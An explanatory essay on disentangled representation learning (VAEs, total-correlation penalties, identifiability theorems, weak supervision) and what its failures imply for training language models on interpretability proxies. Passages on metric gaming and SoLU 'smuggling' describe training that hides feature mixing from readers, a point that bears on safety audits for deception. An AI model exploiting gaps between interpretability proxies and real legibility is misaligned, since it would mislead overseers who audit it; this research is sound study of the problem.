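# What failures in the disentanglement literature predict for training models to be interpretable

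## What does it mean to disentangle a representation, or to train a model to be interpretable?

Disentangled representation learning tries to train neural networks whose internal variables each represent one meaningful property of the data. Its best-known methods date from the late 2010s and work on small images. Researchers hoped that a network could learn the properties that matter from unlabelled images alone and store them in a form people could read. Researchers who now want interpretable language models have a similar hope, and they often use a similar method. They add a term to the training objective, or change the architecture, so that training favours internals a person can understand.

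Suppose every picture in a collection shows one square on a black background, and the pictures differ only in the square's horizontal position, vertical position, size and hue. These four properties are called the factors of variation. A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, but four numbers, one for each factor, are enough to redraw it. A neural network given the picture computes its own list of numbers from it, usually a much shorter one than the 12,288. This list is called the representation, and each number in it is a coordinate.

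A representation is disentangled if each coordinate responds to only one factor. For example, moving a square to the right in an image raises one coordinate and leaves the rest unchanged, while recolouring it changes only a different coordinate. An entangled representation may hold the same information, but moving the square changes six coordinates at once, and each of those six also responds to size or hue. Another program could still use these coordinates, but a person could not say what any single one means. This is only a working intuition. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) points out that the field has no single accepted formal definition.

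### The variational autoencoder and its loss

Most of these methods start from the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced. It consists of two networks that train together. The encoder takes an image $x$ and outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a spread $\sigma_j$ for each coordinate $j$. The value of the coordinate is then a random draw, $z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is standard bell-curve noise. The decoder takes the resulting list $z$ and tries to redraw the image. Training minimizes

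$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)]}_{\text{reconstruction error}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)}_{\text{KL term}}$$

Here $q(z|x)$ is the distribution of codes that the encoder produces for one image, and $p(x|z)$ is the probability that the decoder gives to the original image. The prior, $p(z)$, is a fixed reference distribution: an independent bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, which is zero only when the two coincide. For bell curves it has a simple form:

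$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - \log \sigma_j^2 - 1\big)$$

A coordinate adds nothing to the KL term if its mean is 0 and its spread is 1 for every image, but it is then pure noise and carries no information about the image. To make it carry information, the encoder has to move the means of different images apart or shrink the spreads, and either change raises the KL term. The loss therefore penalizes information in the coordinates, offset by any reduction in reconstruction error, and no part of it refers to factors of variation.

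Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, whose stated aim was an "interpretable factorised representation", made one change. They multiplied the KL term by a number $\beta$, usually greater than 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_\beta = \text{reconstruction error} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, showed the effect on very simple data, a blurred dot that varies only in its horizontal and vertical position. A plain VAE spread these two factors over four coordinates. Changing one coordinate slightly usually moved the dot slightly, but at certain values the dot jumped or the decoder drew two dots. With $\beta$ at 150, the network used two coordinates, and the dot moved smoothly as either one changed.

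Burgess and colleagues hypothesize that a stronger penalty on information lines coordinates up with factors because factors differ in how much they help reconstruction. Drawing a shape a few pixels out of place causes a larger error than drawing it slightly the wrong size, so a network that can encode only a little information should encode position first. And since the encoder adds noise to each coordinate separately, it can give two factors different precision only by putting them in different coordinates. They tested this on dSprites, a standard collection of white shapes that vary in position, size, rotation and outline, and raised the amount of information the model could encode during training. At 3.1 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) the reconstructions captured position alone. Size had appeared by 7.3 nats, the outline by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8. This is good evidence about the order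 in which factors become worth encoding, but weaker evidence about whether coordinates line up with factors, because the test model received the true factors as its input, already in separate slots.

### Penalizing dependence among the coordinates

Raising $\beta$ has a cost: reconstructions get worse. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, and Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, independently traced the cost to the KL term, which bundles several quantities together. Averaged over the data set, it splits into three:

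$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\|p(z))\big] = I(x;z) \;+\; \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)}_{\text{total correlation}} \;+\; \sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_j)\|p(z_j)\big)$$

The mutual information $I(x;z)$ measures how much the code reveals about the image. Total correlation compares $q(z)$, the distribution of codes over the whole data set, with what that distribution would be if the coordinates were independent, and it is zero exactly when they are. The last sum keeps each coordinate close to its bell curve. A large $\beta$ heavily penalizes all three terms, including the mutual information that the decoder needs.

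Both groups therefore left the VAE loss alone and added a penalty on total correlation only:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{reconstruction error} + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\|p(z)\big) + \gamma\,\mathrm{TC}(z)$$

Kim and Mnih's version is FactorVAE and Chen and colleagues' is β-TCVAE. Both have the same objective (the $\beta$ of β-TCVAE equals $1+\gamma$), but they estimate total correlation differently. Calculating it exactly would take too much compute because $q(z)$ mixes contributions from every image. FactorVAE trains an extra classifier to tell real codes from shuffled ones, in which each coordinate comes from a different image. The easier the two are to tell apart, the more the coordinates depend on one another. β-TCVAE uses a weighted estimate from each batch of images and needs no extra network. *A Revisit of Total Correlation in Disentangled Variational Auto-Encoder with Partial Disentanglement*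 (2025) still treats this objective as the standard one for full disentanglement.

The penalty is based on the reasoning that if the true factors vary independently, the coordinates should too. But coordinates can be independent without representing the true factors. Kim and Mnih call low total correlation "necessary but not sufficient", and give the example of an encoder that ignores the image and outputs noise, so that its total correlation is exactly zero. The reconstruction error rules out that case, but not every other. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2018 that there was "no strong evidence linking factorial representations to disentanglement", and presented their own experiments, in which the two occurred together, as the first such evidence.

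### Neurons and features in language models

A language model is a network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Its layers compute lists of numbers called activations, and a neuron is one position in such a list, much like a coordinate in a VAE. But nobody can write down the factors of variation of written language and check the neurons against them.

Individual neurons in a network can be hard to interpret because they often respond to more than one concept. Such neurons are called polysemantic. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a case from an image classifier in which one neuron responded strongly to both dining tables and Greek-style buildings. Researchers have therefore looked for larger units, and use the word "feature" for a direction or unit inside a network that they take to represent one concept. A direction is a weighted combination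 of neurons, so one feature can involve hundreds of neurons, each of which can also be part of hundreds of other features.

The superposition hypothesis may explain the mixing. A layer with 1,000 neurons can have only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but it can have far more that are nearly at right angles. If a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap slightly, most neurons will be polysemantic. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, stress that this is still a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

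Several tools read features from a finished model. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to predict some property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, from the model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It needs no labels, but it has had some of the same problems as the VAEs.

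All such tools explain a model after the fact and leave it as it was. Rudin and colleagues distrust that approach for serious decisions, because an explanation can be true of a simplified stand-in and false of the model. Their example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. By their account, journalists at ProPublica built an approximation to COMPAS in which race was important, and wrongly inferred that race played the same part in COMPAS itself. Rudin and colleagues would rather shape the model during training, and they give the general form:

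$$\min_f \;\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathrm{Loss}(f, z_i) + C\cdot \mathrm{InterpretabilityPenalty}(f)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $z_i$ is a training example (above, $z$ was a code), and $C$ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for interpretability. The disentangling VAEs fit this pattern, with total correlation or the whole KL term as the penalty. Language models trained to have few active neurons or few non-zero weights also fit it.

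### Two ways for a proxy to fail

A computer has to calculate the penalty millions of times during training. It can't calculate human understanding, so the penalty uses an interpretability proxy, a measurable quantity such as sparsity, total correlation or a score for how well a short description fits a neuron. The proxy stands in for legibility, the degree to which people can use a model's internals to explain and correctly predict what it does. The definition includes prediction because an explanation of a neuron is worth little if it doesn't help people predict how the model will treat a new input.

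Even before any training, a proxy for legibility can fail to match how easily people understand a model. Rudin and colleagues note that a model with few parts is usually easier to understand when the data are a table of ages and test results, but they ask whether anyone would find an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels. They also warn that solutions to their own formula "would not necessarily be sufficiently interpretable to use in practice".

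Once training does optimize a proxy, it can fail through underdetermination, which means that many different solutions satisfy the proxy equally well and only some of them are legible. Suppose the dot's horizontal and vertical positions follow independent bell curves of the same width. One network stores horizontal position in one coordinate and vertical position in another, while a second network stores how far the dot lies along each of the two diagonals. The diagonal coordinates are also independent, so total correlation is zero in both networks, and the decoder can redraw the dot equally well from either. Burgess and colleagues' mechanism seems to offer little help here, since horizontal and vertical position matter equally to reconstruction. The objective does not distinguish between the two networks, and Locatello and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, any set of independent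 factors has infinitely many entangled alternatives that fit unlabelled data just as well.

Rudin and colleagues point out that many problems have a large "Rashomon set", a set of different models with nearly the same accuracy, and that the larger this set is, the more likely it is to include an interpretable model. That is a good reason to look for an interpretable model, but training needs labels or an inductive bias to select one. An inductive bias is anything in the architecture, objective or data that makes training prefer one solution over others that fit equally well.

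Metric gaming is a different failure, in which optimization raises the proxy by exploiting the gap between the proxy and legibility, without a matching rise in legibility. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

Barez and colleagues describe something similar in a language-model design called SoLU. Its activation function makes the neurons in a layer compete, so that a strong response in one suppresses the others. More neurons came to respond to a single concept, but the suppressed neurons kept faint activations that mixed many features, and a later step that rescales the layer's output amplified them. They call this "smuggling". Part of the gain in readability was real, but part of the mixing had only moved to where someone reading the strong responses would miss it. This happened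 under ordinary training to predict text, with no reward for looking readable.

A score can have a flaw even if no model has been trained to exploit it. Higgins and colleagues measured disentanglement by holding one factor fixed, varying the rest, and training a simple classifier to identify the fixed factor from differences between codes. Kim and Mnih found a β-VAE that scored 100% on this test while ignoring orientation. Its three active coordinates tracked horizontal position, vertical position and size, so when all three varied, the classifier could infer by elimination that orientation was the fixed factor. No one had trained that model on the score, but training or selecting models by it could have favored those that exploited this flaw.

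Underdetermination and metric gaming need different remedies. More optimization cannot fix underdetermination, because all the competing solutions already satisfy the objective, so training needs more information about which solution is wanted. A sign of underdetermination is that training runs that differ only in their random seed (the number that fixes the chance choices in a run) reach equally good losses with different internals. Metric gaming tends to get worse with more optimization. A sign of it is that the proxy score keeps rising while the score on an independent test of legibility, not used in training, does not.

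### How far the comparison reaches

The central question is when training on an interpretability proxy produces models that people can understand, and when it only improves the proxy score. The answer matters for safety audits, which look for dangerous or hidden behaviour in a model. An auditor who finds no sign of deception among a model's labelled features learns something about the model only if those features reflect what it computes.

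Disentanglement research provides unusually clean evidence on this because whoever generated the pictures in its data sets knows every factor and can check each coordinate against it. But relying on such synthetic data limits what the evidence can prove. Locatello and colleagues' networks had 10 coordinates and took small pictures of sprites, cars and toys as input. Kim and Mnih call their own definition of disentanglement simplistic because it doesn't allow for correlated or hierarchical factors, and they say it suits synthetic data better than most realistic data. The concepts in a language model are surely both correlated and hierarchical, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge that some may have no human name.

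Small image models are evidence about large language models only by analogy. An argument that two solutions score equally well on an objective should transfer best, because it applies to networks of any size as long as its assumptions hold. Evidence about how often training reaches a bad solution should transfer less well. Text has far more structure than pictures of sprites, which might narrow the choice of solutions, but a large model can also represent far more of them, including strange ones. The image experiments don't show which effect is stronger. They do show that disentanglement can fail on simple data. Kim and Mnih observed that robust disentanglement was unsolved even for synthetic images with independent factors.

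## Why can unlabelled data not settle which factors are the right ones, and what can?

When a dot's horizontal and vertical positions follow the same bell curve, the cloud of all its positions is round, so we cannot use unlabelled pictures to tell those two axes from the diagonals. Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that giving the factors some other distribution does not solve this problem.

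### The impossibility theorem

Their theorem concerns $d$ factors, $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$ with $d$ at least 2, that vary independently, so that their joint density is a product, $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. For any such factors there are infinitely many functions $f$ that map the set of possible factor values one-to-one onto itself and satisfy

$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \;\text{ for all } i, j \text{ and almost every } u, \qquad P(z \le u) = P(f(z) \le u) \;\text{ for all } u.$$

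The inequality means that changing any one factor changes every coordinate of $f(z)$, so the representation is fully entangled. The equality means that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$.

Suppose a graphics program draws values of $z$ at random and renders a picture from them. A second program draws values from the same distribution, applies the inverse of $f$, and passes the result to the same renderer. Both programs produce every picture with the same probability, so no number of pictures is enough to tell which program made them. Yet a network whose coordinates line up with the first program's factors is entangled with respect to the second program's. The theorem covers only independent factors. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones but did not prove it.

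The proof constructs $f$ explicitly. Take two factors of a picture of a square, its horizontal position and its size, and scale each to run from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely. Rotating these values directly would fail because the new coordinates would depend on each other. The possible pairs of values fill a unit square, which becomes a diamond when turned by 45 degrees, and in a diamond an extreme value of one coordinate forces the other to the middle. A penalty on total correlation could detect this dependence.

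The proof avoids this by passing through the standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, because a rotation leaves a round Gaussian cloud unchanged. A function $g$ replaces each factor value with its cumulative probability, the share of pictures with a lower value (for a uniform factor between 0 and 1, this changes nothing). A function $h$ then turns that probability into the matching point on the Gaussian, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28. A rotation $A$ mixes the results, and the inverses of $h$ and $g$ bring them back to the original scale:

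$$f(u) = g^{-1}\big(h^{-1}(A\,h(g(u)))\big)$$

With a rotation of 45 degrees, four pictures come out as follows.

| True position and size | As Gaussian values | After rotation | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (0.9, 0.5) | (1.28, 0) | (0.91, 0.91) | (0.82, 0.82) |
| (0.5, 0.9) | (0, 1.28) | (−0.91, 0.91) | (0.18, 0.82) |
| (0.9, 0.9) | (1.28, 1.28) | (0, 1.81) | (0.5, 0.97) |

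Moving the square from the middle of the picture towards the right edge, from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.5), raises both new coordinates to 0.82. Enlarging it instead lowers one of them to 0.18 and raises the other to 0.82. Over the whole data set, though, the new coordinates are still uniform and independent. The pictures at (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.9) differ in both position and size, but in only one new coordinate. Someone who took the new coordinates for the real factors would conclude that position and size were the entangled ones.

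Any angle that is not a multiple of 90 degrees works as well as 45, which is why the family is infinite. For more than two factors, Locatello and colleagues use reflections instead of rotations. The reflections depend on a number that can be chosen freely, so there are again infinitely many. A variational autoencoder's prior is already Gaussian, so the conversion to a Gaussian isn't needed. Its coordinates can be rotated freely as long as the decoder first rotates them back.

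### The older result in nonlinear ICA

Statisticians knew of this problem long before anyone trained a VAE. Independent component analysis (ICA) is the task of recovering independent sources from mixtures of them, such as individual signals from several recordings that each contain all of them. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains that the sources cannot be recovered if the mixing is linear and the sources are Gaussian, because any rotation of the sources fits the data equally well. If the sources are not Gaussian, this symmetry disappears and they become identifiable, which means that the data and the assumptions determine them up to harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling.

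This rescue fails once the mixing can be nonlinear. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the argument to Georges Darmois, who showed in 1952 how to manufacture an independent variable out of any two measurements. Let the measurements be people's height, $x_1$, and foot length, $x_2$, and replace each foot length with its rank among people of the same height:

$$g(x_1, x_2) = P(X_2 < x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1)$$

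Someone of any height is equally likely to have any rank, so rank is independent of height, and the two together still determine both measurements. But the construction could also have started from height plus foot length, or almost any other combination, and produced a different pair of components that are just as independent.

Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalized the point in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (1999). They showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if nothing restricts the mixing functions, and how to construct whole families of them. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge this work and say their main novelty is explicitly constructing a second set of factors, each of which depends on every original factor. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe the theorem as "a slight variation" on Darmois. Both descriptions seem fair. The mathematics was old, but the disentanglement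 methods of 2017 and 2018 still relied heavily on independence, and the new version was in a form that their users could not easily miss.

### Room for success

The theorem covers arbitrary ways of generating data, so it ignores whatever structure real data may have. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), a short follow-up by the same authors, makes this point and adds that some models may naturally converge on the true $z$ instead of $f(z)$. On its reading, success needs inductive biases in both the model and the data. The model has to prefer some solutions over others, and the data have to be such that the preferred solutions are the true ones. More unlabelled data can't substitute for these biases. The commentary points out that the impossibility holds even with infinitely many examples, when simple supervised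 methods are sure to converge on the right answer.

An ordinary VAE already has a bias of this kind. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) cites a proof by Rolínek and others that VAEs favour coordinates resembling local principal components, which are perpendicular directions chosen by how much the data vary along them. This bias can select one rotation over others, but it favours directions in which pictures vary a lot, and these need not match the properties a person would name.

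So the theorem doesn't rule out a VAE that disentangles every data set anyone cares about. But nobody could confirm this from how well the model fits unlabelled pictures, because a disentangled solution and an entangled one can fit them equally well. To confirm it, someone has to compare the model's coordinates with the true factors. How often real training runs happen to find a disentangled solution is an empirical question, which Locatello and colleagues tested on more than 12,000 models.

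Some researchers have tried to turn a bias into a guarantee by restricting how factors can produce data. The restriction must be strong enough to identify the factors without excluding the cases of interest. Requiring that small changes in different factors always move the data in perpendicular directions and by equal amounts is too strong. Hyvärinen and colleagues prove that only linear mixing meets this requirement, so it excludes every nonlinear case of interest. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) does better by assuming structural sparsity, which limits which factors influence which observed variables. Under this assumption, the factors can be identified up to their order and a separate transformation of each, without labels or other side information.

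That is an exception to the pessimistic reading of the theorem, but its assumption is demanding, and a follow-up, *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023), acknowledges that it has practical limitations. In pictures of a coloured square, position, size and hue all affect the same pixels, so this kind of sparsity does little to help separate them. Researchers are still looking for better restrictions. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) takes a geometric approach to identifying nonlinear mixtures, and *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) proposes independence between mechanisms as the guiding principle.

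### A hundred labels

The impossibility result assumes that the learner is given only pictures, so it no longer applies once someone supplies the true factor values for a few of them. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) tested how few labelled pictures are enough. They trained more than 52,000 models on four image collections, with either 100 or 1,000 labelled pictures. A hundred pictures are 0.01% of dSprites, the collection of white shapes, and 0.5% of Cars3D, a collection of rendered cars.

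They used the labels in two ways. In the first, they trained VAEs without labels, in batches of 36 with different settings and random seeds, and used the labels only to pick the best model in each batch. The selection worked, since for two of the three disentanglement scores they tried, a score computed from 100 labelled pictures ranked the models much as most scores on 10,000 test pictures did. In the second, they added a term to the training loss that ties each of the first few coordinates to one labelled factor. With 100 labels, this did better than selection in 70.5% of comparisons. A network trained on the labels alone did worse than either method. The models evidently learned mostly from the unlabelled pictures, and the labels were mainly useful for choosing which version to keep.

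Even with coarse or noisy labels, training on them usually beat using them only for model selection. It won 64.8% of comparisons when Locatello and colleagues sorted the factor values into five bins, and 67.5% when they gave each value a 10% chance of being random. Leaving factors unlabelled reduced the benefit more. When each picture had labels for only two randomly chosen factors, training on 100 labels was no better than using them for selection, and it regained an advantage only with 1,000 labels, when it won 62.6% of comparisons.

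This is strong evidence for these data sets, but it is experimental and has no identifiability theorem behind it. It also assumes that somebody can list the factors in advance. Concept bottlenecks, which are networks that must route their output through named concepts, depend on the same assumption. Locatello and colleagues concede that labelling is impossible when people can't interpret the observations. They also note that researchers who pick good runs by looking at the pictures are already supplying supervision and should acknowledge it.

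### Pairs that share factors

Labels are unnecessary if pictures come in pairs that differ in only some of their factors, as neighbouring frames of a video often do. Suppose two frames show the square at (0.5, 0.5) and at (0.9, 0.5), and training uses the fact that exactly one factor changes between them. Only one of the true coordinates changes, but both rotated coordinates change, from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.82, 0.82), so this single pair rules out the rotated coordinates.

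Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, proved a general version. In their setting, each pair differs in $k$ out of $d$ factors, and $S$ is the set of factors that the two pictures share. The learner has to know $k$, but not which factors changed. The proof also needs continuous factors, a smooth and invertible renderer, unlimited pairs, and the condition

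$$P(S \cap S' = \{i\}) > 0 \quad \text{for every factor } i,$$

where $S$ and $S'$ come from two independently drawn pairs. In words, there must be some chance that factor $i$ is the only one that both pairs hold fixed. If size and hue always changed together, no two pairs could isolate either, and the guarantee would lapse. When the conditions hold, any model that matches the distribution of pairs recovers every factor, up to their order and a separate rescaling of each.

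The condition is strict. Every pair shares $d-k$ factors, so two pairs can overlap in a single factor only if $k$ is at least $(d-1)/2$. With seven factors, at least three have to change each time. But in the experiments, the method worked best when fewer factors changed, so the theorem does not fully explain its success.

The practical method also does not need to know $k$. For each pair, it measures how much the encoder's outputs differ in each coordinate and sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest differences. It treats coordinates below the threshold as shared and averages them, so both pictures get the same value there. Locatello and colleagues compared 6,000 models trained on pairs with 9,000 trained on single pictures, across five data sets, one of real images of a robot arm. The models trained on pairs were consistently better disentangled, and they were competitive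 even with the best of the others as chosen using full labels. In most cases they did best with $\beta = 1$, the plain VAE loss, which suggests that the extra pressure of β-VAE had been a poor substitute for information the data lacked.

Wrong information did lower performance, however, when Locatello and colleagues tested one of the older methods that take as input which factor changed. They specified one changed factor but let others change as well. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) provides a framework for working out what each kind of weak supervision guarantees. It covers labels for some factors, pairs that match on a factor, and pairs ranked by a factor. The paper's experiments confirmed both the predicted limits and the predicted successes.

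### Time, class and other side information

Another way to identify the true factors is to observe something besides the picture, such as the time of a recording or the class of an object, that changes how the factors are distributed. In the stage of the construction where position and size are Gaussian, suppose both have variance 1 in pictures from the morning, but position has variance 4 in the afternoon. The rotated coordinates are independent in the morning, but in the afternoon the cloud of points is an ellipse and the rotated coordinates have a correlation of 0.6. Only the true axes give independent coordinates at both times.

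Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that independence has to hold separately within each segment of the data, so every new segment adds constraints that a false solution must also meet. The idea began with time series, and *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) extended it to any observed variable that makes the components independent once its value is known.

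Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) brought it to VAEs in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*. They first prove that a model is never identifiable if its prior is the same for every data point, whatever shape the prior has. Their iVAE instead uses a prior $p(z \mid u)$ that depends on the side information $u$. They prove that its factors are identifiable, up to their order and a separate transformation of each, under several conditions. The factors must be independent given $u$, different factor values must give different noise-free data, and each factor's distribution must belong to a standard family with a few adjustable parameters. The number of distinct values of $u$ must be at least the number of factors times the number of parameters per factor, plus one, so five factors whose means and variances both change would need at least 11 segments. The changes must also not simply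 repeat one another.

However, Khemakhem and colleagues prove that if the factors are Gaussian and only their means change with $u$, no amount of such variation removes the ambiguity. The cloud moves but stays round, so the rotated coordinates remain independent in every segment. Side information therefore helps only if it changes the factors' distribution in the right way, which may be hard to check for a practitioner who can't see the factors.

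In Khemakhem and colleagues' main simulation, five sources varied over 40 segments of 1,000 samples each. The iVAE's coordinates had a mean correlation above 0.95 with the true sources, while a plain VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE failed to recover them. This confirms the theory more than it shows practical success, because they generated the data to satisfy their own assumptions. After publication, they found an error in their proof extending the theorem to discrete observations and retracted that claim. They now say only that their experiments strongly suggest that identifiability is achievable for discrete observations.

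In a small example from the same paper, a network meets its training objective without producing the intended result. An earlier method, time-contrastive learning, trains a network to classify which segment each observation came from, on the theory that the network has to separate the sources to do this well. Khemakhem and colleagues made data in which the changing mean of one variable was enough to identify the segment. The network classified accurately but left the sources mixed.

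More recent work refines the conditions without changing the basic picture. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) still starts from the 1999 result and requires side information that makes the factors' distributions "sufficiently diverse". It addresses how many samples identification takes, which theorems that assume unlimited data leave open. *Synergy Between Sufficient Changes and Sparse Mixing Procedure for Disentangled Representation Learning* (2025) combines changes in the factors' distributions with sparse mixing, so that neither has to identify the factors on its own.

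### Interventions

Intervening on the factors provides more information than observing them. A perfect intervention sets a factor to a chosen value regardless of its usual causes. Ahuja, Mahajan and Wang (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, prove that data from such interventions identify the factors up to order and scale. The proof uses the combinations of values that can occur. If one factor causes another, its value limits the values the other can take, and intervening on the second factor removes that limit. Imperfect interventions give a weaker result, in which each recovered coordinate may still mix a few factors. Unlike most of the results above, neither result requires the factors to be independent.

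Other results replace one requirement with another. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions* (2023) requires linear mixing and a separate intervention on each factor. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) allows nonlinear mixing, and its basic theorem covers two causal variables with one perfect intervention on each. The learner doesn't need to know which variable each intervention affected.

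Even with the right variables, we may not know what happens when someone changes them. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) gives an example with two hidden variables and three actions. The data identify both variables up to order and scale, but the causal model over them is not a valid description of the actions as interventions, so using it to predict an action's effect could give the wrong answer.

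### When the factors are correlated

Tall people tend to have long feet, but people of the same height can still differ in foot length, and we can easily imagine changing one without the other. Most disentanglement methods penalize any dependence between coordinates, however, and Träuble and colleagues show that this hinders disentanglement when the factors are correlated.

Träuble and colleagues compare how well two models fit the data. A disentangled VAE with independent coordinates would store height in one and foot length in the other. It would then generate tall people with tiny feet far more often than they occur in the data, so it would fit the data poorly. An entangled model can use one coordinate for overall size and another for deviations from the usual proportions, which can actually be independent. Träuble and colleagues prove that, with correlated factors and an independent prior,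 a model can match the data distribution perfectly only if it is entangled. The proof assumes that a smooth, invertible map from the factors to independent coordinates exists. This result is worse for disentanglement than the 2019 theorem, in which entangled and disentangled solutions fit the data equally well.

To test whether this pressure affects real methods, they trained 4,260 models. They correlated one pair of factors by favouring training pictures whose two values lay close to a straight line, so that a high value of one usually came with a high value of the other. The probability of choosing a picture fell with its distance from the line, following a bell curve of width $\sigma$, so a smaller $\sigma$ means a stronger correlation. All other factors stayed independent. For each data set and correlation strength, they trained 180 unsupervised models, one for each combination of six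 VAE methods, six settings per method and five random seeds. They then scored how hard it was to separate each pair of factors in the codes, with higher scores meaning more entanglement.

| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Median of other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
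| MPI3D: two joints of a robot arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |

On Shapes3D, a collection of rendered three-dimensional scenes, the strongest correlation raised the correlated pair's score to about four times that of the other pairs. The effect was in the same direction but much smaller on the other two data sets, so the size of the problem depends on the data. In the entangled Shapes3D models, much as the theory predicts, one coordinate changed size and angle together, along the line of the correlation, and another moved across that line. The model with the best overall disentanglement score out of 180 had this flaw, and Träuble and colleagues found that standard scores computed over all factors did not reveal it.

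The entangled models could still distinguish the two factors. One of them could reconstruct objects with a large size and a small viewing angle, a combination with zero probability in its training data, and it placed them sensibly among its existing codes. The decoder could use this information, but a person reading the coordinates one at a time would have misread them.

A few labels repaired most of the damage, and so did paired pictures. Träuble and colleagues used labelled examples to find the two entangled coordinates, then replaced them with the output of a linear regression that predicts the true factors. With 100 labels, the Shapes3D score fell from 0.38 to 0.17, and 10,000 labels brought it only to 0.15. This repair changes how people read the model but not the trained network. It also failed in some settings, such as when a correlated factor was a category with no natural order.

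Training on pairs that differed in one factor worked better, and often gave perfect disentanglement scores however strong the correlation was. This held even though the pairs followed the same correlation, so a change in one correlated factor was usually tiny. Such pairs are easy to get from video of a moving robot arm. Träuble and colleagues note that they may be impossible to obtain when the factor is a person's sex or race, which nobody can change while keeping the rest of the person the same.

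## What happened when more than 12,000 disentanglement models were trained and scored?

The impossibility theorem leaves open how often ordinary training finds a disentangled representation. To measure this, Locatello and colleagues trained 12,600 models, one for each combination of six methods, seven image datasets, six regularization strengths per method, and 50 random seeds. The regularization strength is the number that multiplies a method's extra penalty, such as the $\beta$ of β-VAE. Repeating the study would take about two and a half years on one graphics processor.

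The six methods were β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, AnnealedVAE, DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II. AnnealedVAE, from Burgess and colleagues, lets the coordinates carry more information as training goes on. The two DIP-VAE methods penalize covariance, the tendency of two coordinates to rise and fall together. The images came from dSprites, Cars3D, Shapes3D, SmallNORB (pictures of toys) and three harder variants of dSprites. The variants gave the shapes random colours, a background of noise, or a background of patches from Edvard Munch's *The Scream*.

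Every model had the same architecture, with ten coordinates, and trained for 300,000 steps. Locatello and colleagues chose the range of strengths before they saw any results, so they could not tune one method more carefully than another. They gave each model six disentanglement scores, which compare its coordinates with the true factors in different ways.

### Dependence fell in the samples and rose in the means

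Most of these methods penalize different numbers from the ones people read. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalize total correlation in the sampled representation, which is the set of noisy draws that the decoder receives. Researchers usually read the encoder's means instead, because the noise doesn't help them learn what a coordinate stands for. All six scores in the study also use the means.

Locatello and colleagues computed both versions for 10,000 images per model. They fitted a multivariate bell curve to each version and calculated its total correlation, which depends only on the covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

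$$\mathrm{TC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\log|\mathrm{diag}(\Sigma)| - \log|\Sigma|\big)$$

For two coordinates with correlation $\rho$, this equals $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-\rho^2)$. It is zero if they are uncorrelated and infinite if they are perfectly correlated.

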